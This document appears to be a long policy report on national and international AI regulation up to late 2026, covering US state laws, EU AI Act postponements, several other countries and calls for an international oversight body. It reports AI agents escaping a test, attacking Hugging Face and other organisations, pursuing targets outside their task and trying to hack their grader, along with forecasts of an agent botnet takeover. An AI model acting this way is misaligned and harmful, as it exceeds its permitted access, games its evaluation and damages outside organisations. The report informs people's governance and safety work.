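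California has the most developed exception to the federal wait-and-see approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, objecting that it targeted models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. In September 2025 he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

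SB 53 requires developers to publish and follow a framework, which had been voluntary, but it leaves most of the framework's content to them. A company therefore faces more legal trouble for breaking a cautious framework than for following a weak one. Outsiders can at least compare what each company wrote with what it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar plan, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Its main duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has binding rules for particular uses of AI. It bars companies from offering AI as a therapist, with fines of up to $10,000, and bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. These rules apply to businesses that use or sell AI products for those purposes, regardless of who trained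 the underlying model.

The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 does not sit until January 2027, so the elections did not immediately change the law. Two weeks after the vote, Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) still described American AI regulation as a patchwork of sector-specific and state laws.

### Review, guidance and the White House Accord

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order that provided for government review of new frontier AI models before release, though developers could choose whether to take part. The administration also briefly put export controls on Anthropic's models. Export controls carry penalties and require no new act of Congress, so an American government can use existing law to restrict a frontier model quickly. However, it can lift the controls just as quickly. Export controls are also designed to keep technology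 from foreigners, so imposing them does little to establish whether a model is safe for people in the United States.

In September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He also announced that official documents would call the technology "super intelligence". Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, and Trump and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called the heads of the AI companies to a meeting at the White House. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump described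 the arrangement as self-policing, the Associated Press reported.

An outside auditor would go further than the promises of 2023, which let companies choose what outsiders saw. The audit's value depends on details that a voluntary accord leaves to the signatories, especially who picks the auditor, which records the auditor can examine and whether the findings are made public. A company could also withdraw if an audit became inconvenient.

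More detailed guidance followed on 16 October, when three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the resulting actions do not count, because the agent did not depart from its instructions on its own. The agencies also define near misses. They advise companies to give agents as little access as possible, be able to shut them down quickly, and expect them to find flaws in their confinement. Companies may ignore the guidance for now, but a future law on incident reporting could use its definitions.

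### Six other countries

Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then advise the companies involved, but it carries no penalties. Officials justified the act by saying that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens were anxious about the technology. They relied on the criminal code and existing laws for each industry to punish harm.

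India's technology ministry concluded in its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 that the country did not need a separate AI law, given the current assessment of the risks. It has since made binding rules for one problem it considered urgent, requiring online platforms to label AI-generated images, sound and video. Singapore has published voluntary model frameworks for companies and free tools for testing AI systems. Lee Wan Sie, an official at the country's media and technology regulator, told CNBC in 2023 that the government wanted to learn how people were using AI before deciding whether more regulation was necessary.

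Australia and Canada both proposed binding AI rules but did not adopt them. In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, a category that could have included the most capable general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the guardrails and relied on existing laws, with a new AI safety institute to advise on gaps. Canada's government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister that May, said he would focus more on adopting AI and less on warnings and regulation.

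Switzerland took a middle course in February 2025, when its government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights and to change Swiss law where the convention requires it, mostly sector by sector. The convention binds states that ratify it, but it mainly covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no programme for testing frontier models.

| Country | Main instrument and date | Penalties for frontier developers | Stated reason for restraint | Status |
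|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Five principles for existing regulators, 2023 | None specific to frontier AI | Risks poorly understood; support for innovation | No frontier AI bill; cyber bill still before Parliament at the end of November 2026 |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary commitments, 2023; White House Accord, 2026 | None under either | American dominance; cost of differing state laws | No comprehensive federal law |
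| Japan | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | None | Japan lags in AI; existing laws punish harm | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| India | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | None | Current risks do not call for a separate law | Binding labels for AI-generated media since February 2026 |
| Singapore | Model frameworks, from 2019 | None | Learn how people use AI first | Framework for AI agents since January 2026 |
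| Australia | National AI Plan, 2025 | None | Existing laws can cover most harms | Mandatory guardrails dropped from the plan |
| Canada | Voluntary code for generative AI, 2023 | None | Adoption and economic growth | 2022 bill lapsed in January 2025 |
| Switzerland | Government decision, February 2025 | None | Protect rights without holding back innovation | Draft legislation due by the end of 2026 |

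### Documented reasons and suspected ones

Only some of the official reasons depend on evidence about risk. Sunak and Lee wanted to understand AI before writing laws for it. A government that holds this view should become more willing to act as it learns more, and Burnham's change of tone fits this. India and Australia argued mainly that existing law was adequate. A serious incident that the law did not cover could disprove this. The American government's main argument was about competition with other countries. New evidence of danger does not rebut that argument, because a country that fears falling behind will fear it just as much if the technology proves dangerous.

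Critics suspect other motives. Hansen believes that large American technology companies shaped Labour's policy, and he points to the money they spend on influencing governments and to Britain's technology deal with the Trump administration. He is inferring this influence, since he offers no document that connects a particular company's lobbying to the missing bill. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay aligned with Washington. The report is some evidence of that motive, though weaker than an official record would be.

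In the House of Commons letter, Onwurah called it a clear conflict of interest for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to take a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public agency that funds research. His roles show that the same people move between government and the industry, but not that Anthropic wanted Britain to wait. The company has supported some binding rules, including California's SB 53.

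In the United States, investors and executives including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour light national rules over state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The spending is good evidence of what each camp wanted from the 2026 elections, but it doesn't show that the money changed politicians' views, because those who received help may already have held them.

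Companies also attract suspicion when they lobby for regulation. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious". According to Fladgate, Ferguson thought that companies seeking such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations might be "moat digging", or protecting themselves from smaller competitors. Lobbying can therefore explain why a government adopts a rule as well as why it doesn't. To show that lobbying caused a delay, a critic would need evidence of what ministers intended before the companies spoke to them and what they changed afterwards.

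### Whether companies kept their promises

The most systematic evidence concerns the White House commitments of 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score what the 16 companies had disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

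A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept the promise. The company may have protected its weights well without disclosing how, since a full description would help thieves. A government that relies on voluntary commitments can't distinguish such a company from one that protected its weights poorly unless someone examines the security measures in confidence.

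Disputes over individual releases are harder to settle because the commitments are vague about timing. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the main safety documents weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was honouring them. The commitments called for transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results, so each side could defend its interpretation.

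Companies also revise their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its policy to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and no longer committed itself to the earlier kind of pause. Both companies published the changes, so neither deceived anyone, but a government that had relied on the original promise lost it without having any say.

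Incident reporting may be the weakest area. Irwin cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May 2026 and that company officials knew about it for weeks before the public did. The 2023 commitments set no deadline for the company to disclose it. California's 15-day limit would be firmer, but it covers only incidents that meet the law's definition of a critical incident, and the developer is the first to judge whether one qualifies.

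## Laws that were passed and then postponed

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so some governments chose to legislate. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and South Korea and Colorado passed broad AI laws the same year. All three later postponed some of the duties or penalties. Brazil's Senate also approved a bill in 2024, but the lower house has not voted on it.

### The European timetable

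The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few practices and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling borders. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were negotiating. A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, so lawmakers added separate duties for the companies that provide such models, as Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) recounts. The duties were to start in stages, but an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of the dates.

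| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI; disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
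| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

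The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has the power to examine the models. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

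In mid-2025, CEPA thought these duties would most likely be postponed by 12 to 24 months along with the high-risk rules. The duties were not postponed, so the EU has delayed its rules for hiring software and medical devices while regulating the models at issue in warnings about loss of control.

### Standards that were not ready

The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as that they be accurate enough for their purpose and that people be able to oversee them. Technical standards turn these requirements into steps that engineers can follow. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements it covers. Without a standard, a company must work out for itself how to comply, and risks a regulator disagreeing.

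The two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed an autumn 2025 deadline and then aimed for the end of 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, blames the complexity of the task, limited resources and a tight schedule. The committee was one of the largest and most diverse in European standards work, and it had to reach consensus on some requirements that existing international work did not cover. Its members also argued about working methods and who could take part, he says.

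In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the final vote on drafts that did well in public consultation and deal with any comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Companies would get standards sooner, but some might have known flaws.

According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the first harmonised standard was adopted on 12 July 2026, three weeks before the original start date, and took legal effect on 14 October. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises, documents and maintains its work on an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

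Public authorities were late too. Besides the delays in appointing national regulators, the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems.

### The rejected trigger

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act. The high-risk rules would start only after the Commission formally decided that adequate standards and guidance were available. They would then apply after six months to the listed uses and after 12 months to AI in products, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes. If no decision came, they would start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. If the Commission had decided on 1 December 2026, for example, the rules for hiring software, a listed use, would have applied from 1 June 2027, six months before the final date.

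The trigger had some logic, since the delay would have lasted only as long as its cause. But companies might have had only six months' notice before the law took effect, and SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could complicate matters. The Commission would also have decided when the law took effect, although its own late guidance was part of the reason for the delay. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both rejected the trigger. Fudan University concludes that they were willing to grant more time but reluctant to let the Commission decide the dates.

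Lawmakers instead turned the Commission's final dates into fixed ones, so companies got the longest delay on offer even if the standards are finished early. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. But lawmakers have already moved the date once, and they will face the same problem again if important standards are missing in late 2027.

Negotiations broke down in late April 2026 over AI in products. Germany and other member states, backed by industrial federations, wanted product-safety laws alone to cover it. The 7 May deal granted this only for machinery, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. Only 23 members had abstained in March, when Parliament voted on its negotiating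 position. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

For some systems the delay could be permanent. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new start date stays outside the rules unless its design changes significantly. Under the amendment, one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sold its first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 could go on selling it to other private employers for years. Software changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption, but companies will have a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

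### The Commission's reasons and the replies

The European Commission argued that enforcing the rules before the standards and regulators were ready would raise costs and slow innovation. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the whole package could save €297 million to €433 million, less than €1 per person in the EU. The Commission expected no effect on fundamental rights because the requirements themselves would stay the same. This overlooks the delay itself, since requirements that start in December 2027 will not help an applicant whom a flawed hiring system rejects early that year.

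The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the changes technical and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But it could have compared a shorter delay with a longer one, or considered starting with the requirements whose standards were closest to completion. It estimated the savings from waiting but not the harm in the meantime.

Critics suspected that industry had too much influence. According to Fudan University, lobbying watchdogs and researchers noted that company representatives far outnumbered civil society groups at five "reality check" meetings held by the Commission. The EU's data protection authorities objected to two other parts of the package, one that would have made it easier to process sensitive personal data and another that would have let some companies skip registering their systems. The final law included the delay industry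 wanted, but it partly met the authorities' objections by allowing sensitive data to be processed to detect bias only where strictly necessary.

Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the amendment from the opposite side, because she thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, considered a delay acceptable but feared that the law would lose momentum if the delay was long. Duball (2025) reports in *Navigate 2025* that McNamara saw both American pressure and the late guidance as signs that a pause was coming.

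Unfinished standards are the best-documented cause of the delay, and would have given even a government that ignored lobbyists a reason to wait. Industry pressure and worries about competitiveness made the delay politically easier. The Council's statement on the final vote, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, presented the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. American pressure is less convincing as the main cause, because the EU left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies.

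### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, but the government postponed its penalties. Companies must tell users about generative AI, label some of its output and manage the risks of high-impact uses such as medical care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must also identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as those involving deaths.

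The main cause was industry pressure, especially from start-ups that said they needed more time to prepare. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, so the end of the grace period will change little for a frontier developer.

Colorado's delay of its AI act led to a change of policy. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, but he worried about its effect on the industry and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. The act was meant to protect people from discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, so it did not specifically target frontier models. Business groups and consumer advocates could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed the act to 30 June 2026.

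Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Industry opposition and legislative deadlock explain the first postponement, which came before both the order and the lawsuit. Federal pressure may have contributed to the replacement, but Polis and many businesses already wanted a narrower law.

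### Brazil's pending bill

Brazil has no AI duties to postpone because its bill has not become law. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has still not passed it. Like the AI Act, the bill sets stricter requirements for riskier uses, and it would allow fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Deputies have had to settle disputes over how strict the rules should be and whether developers should pay artists and publishers for training data, and the general election of October 2026 left them less time.

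Brazil's AI bill stalled because of legislative deadlock, with industry lobbying on several of the disputed points. In July 2025 the United States opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital policies, among other subjects. The bill had already been with the Chamber for months by then, so American pressure can't explain why it initially stalled.

### China's targeted rules

People sometimes describe China as having no AI regulation because it has no general AI law. In fact, it has had binding rules for longer than the EU:

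- Rules on recommendation algorithms have applied since March 2022. Among other things, they require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations.
- Rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and other synthetic media, have applied since January 2023.
- Rules on generative AI services have applied since August 2023. A provider whose public service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.
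- Rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since September 2025.

In China, the developer of a public chatbot faces official checks that neither Britain nor the American federal government requires. But these checks focus on harm to users and on content, including political content. The generative AI rules do not cover models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering them. The rules therefore do little about loss of control before release.

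China has no general AI law because its strategy changed; the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 still included one. Regulators can issue and revise targeted rules faster than the legislature can pass a broad act, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. Competition with the United States may also have made Chinese leaders wary of burdening their companies, although this is an inference from their wider policy.

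### Whether Europe's experience discouraged others

CEPA claims that few countries followed the EU because they considered its law premature, but it names no government that gave this reason. Duball cites Japan and South Korea as countries whose frameworks differ from the AI Act. This is evidence that they made different choices, but not that Europe's problems deterred them.

The dates count against a strong version of the claim. Britain chose to rely on existing regulators in March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. South Korea, Colorado and Brazil's Senate all approved broad AI legislation in 2024, while the EU was finishing its own, so the EU's example had not deterred them. India and Australia mainly justified their restraint by saying that existing law was adequate, which they could have believed whatever the EU did.

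A weaker version is more plausible. Once the EU moved to postpone its high-risk rules, companies elsewhere could argue that their own governments should not go first. South Korea's grace period fits this, since the ministry settled its plans while the EU was preparing its delay. Colorado's first postponement fits less well because it came three months before the Commission published its proposal. European leaders were already calling for a pause by then, however. In both places, local companies also had their own reasons to ask for more time.

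## How warnings of extinction became calls for an international body

While governments postponed their own rules, a growing number of scientists, executives and politicians called for international oversight. Between 2023 and 2026, different people contributed the four parts of their argument: AI systems may escape human control, the harm would cross borders, no country can prevent it alone, and rivals will not trust each other's promises unless someone checks them. The best-known warning of extinction did not propose an institution.

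### The proposals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and wanted governments to impose one if the companies refused. They did not say who would verify it, and no leading developer paused.

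In *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever predicted that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of this at first, and individual countries could then put it into practice. The three leaders also suggested a yearly limit on how much frontier AI capabilities could advance. They wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to each country.

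Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but Meta's leaders did not sign.

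The short statement gave no cause, probability or remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do next could sign it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers said they wanted to open up discussion of severe risks that people found hard to raise. But the statement's comparison with nuclear war suggested a remedy, because governments already manage nuclear risks partly through inspection. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI.

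António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, responded at a press briefing that June, recorded in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He admired the IAEA's expertise and regulatory powers, though he called those powers limited. He added that only member states could create such an agency, and that fear of a future catastrophe should not distract them from the harm digital technology was already doing. He later appointed an advisory body on AI, which decided in September 2024 not to recommend a new agency yet. Its members thought one with powers to verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew.

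### Four summits

Governments took up the warning at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | What it contained on severe risk | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; problems of control | A scientific report on AI risks, led by Bengio |
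| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Models that evade human oversight or help people make biological or chemical weapons | Safety promises from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | No catastrophic risks | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | Security in general terms | Voluntary plans for sharing AI resources |

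At Bletchley, the governments themselves wrote that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries could best address them together. The United States and China both signed, but they did not both sign a text that mentioned catastrophe at any later summit in the series.

The Seoul promises were more specific. The 16 companies, including Zhipu AI of China, agreed to define the point at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company could set its own threshold, and no outside body had the job of checking.

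In Paris the hosts were more interested in investment and spreading access to AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. America and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, but Britain did so partly for the opposite reason. It complained that the statement did not adequately address national security or make clear how global governance would work.

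A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, Altman again said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States signed the final declaration, which relied on voluntary measures.

Severe risk became less prominent in these statements as more countries signed them. Many of the new signatories probably had more immediate concerns about AI, such as whether their own people would have access to it. None of the four statements proposed an international body that could enter a developer's premises.

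### Red lines and a proposed ban

Campaigners argued for a stronger agreement at the UN. On 22 September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and Ahmet Üzümcü, who had led the organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites.

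The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that AI must not cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers argued that separate national efforts could not control a borderless technology, and pointed to earlier international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning.

The statement did not specify the limits. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* contrasts it with a statement from the year before, which several senior Chinese scientists had signed. The earlier statement proposed bans on AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or deliberately does badly in tests. If governments had adopted the ban on autonomous cyberattacks, AI agents would have broken it in July 2026. According to Transformer,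 American opposition made an agreement unlikely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the call for red lines, although some of their senior employees had. By early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, governments had reached no agreement.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until the public strongly supported development and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people who rarely agree about politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Obama. The statement named no body to enforce the ban, but an enforcer would have to look inside the companies, because outsiders might learn about a banned system only after a developer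 had built it.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Some prominent people called for AI regulation without proposing an inspectorate. In March 2026, the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, issued a declaration with Bengio and other AI experts. The declaration, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), asked governments to regulate AI companies and called for a more inclusive global dialogue, with an essential role for the UN. It emphasised weapons, surveillance, discrimination and the environmental cost of data centres. It warned that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic, but did not mention extinction or loss of control.

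Then AI systems began to break into real organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of the chance as above 10%.

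Four days after Coxon's warning, Amodei called for slower progress. In January he had dismissed a substantial slowdown as untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody had a way to enforce a deal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them.

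Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast, which depends on capabilities continuing to grow quickly.

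Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Amodei made checking central to his argument, but he did not propose a new international agency.

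He also rejects the idea that he should have supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a slowdown is more useful now because current models misbehave and researchers can find out why. The argument is plausible for research on the models themselves, but governments could have used the extra time to draft laws or train inspectors.

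Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep it out of global governance. Amodei's conditions partly support the newspaper's claim, since China would have to slow down without any promise that it could catch up. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

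On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Common standards would help inspectors in different countries compare results, but would not give anyone a right to inspect. The day before the briefing, Guterres had called in his farewell address for the "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern it.

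Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, called on every government to act without waiting for the others. He wanted them to license AI systems before development and before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, stop AI from improving itself, and exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. These demands are more drastic than anything the three executives proposed. They suggest that someone can take the risk of extinction very seriously and still think national law should come first.

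In November, Amodei moved closer to supporting national law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic had already called for binding audits before the summer's incidents, but the speed limits would go further by restricting development itself.

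### The Stubb–Støre call

The red-lines campaign had attracted former leaders. On 21 September 2026, Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched an appeal by serving ones. They made three demands, which appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
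- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

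Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA and said that warnings from AI companies had prompted the initiative, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The call is worded more cautiously than his comparison suggests. OpenAI's leaders had described an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their release, whereas the institution in the call would "enable verification", which could mean sending its own inspectors or only helping national inspectors share findings. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes, the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

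The leaders address their demand for testing to companies, which cannot make testing mandatory for their competitors, and do not ask governments to require it by law. They also ask for tests before deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time. More testing could create more opportunities for such escapes unless the tests are secure.

At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the official count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Finland had two signatories, Stubb and Prime Minister Petteri Orpo, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of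 the European Commission. Press counts of the countries are higher. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 and Aguirre gives 22, probably because each counted a Finnish signatory or von der Leyen as a separate country.

According to Stanciuc, the United States and China, which lead frontier AI development, had not signed by the day after the launch, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India. Many of the signatories were middle powers, which would be exposed to an AI accident but could do little to prevent it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he signed because the risks cross borders and so "effective safeguards will require international cooperation", The Straits Times reports.

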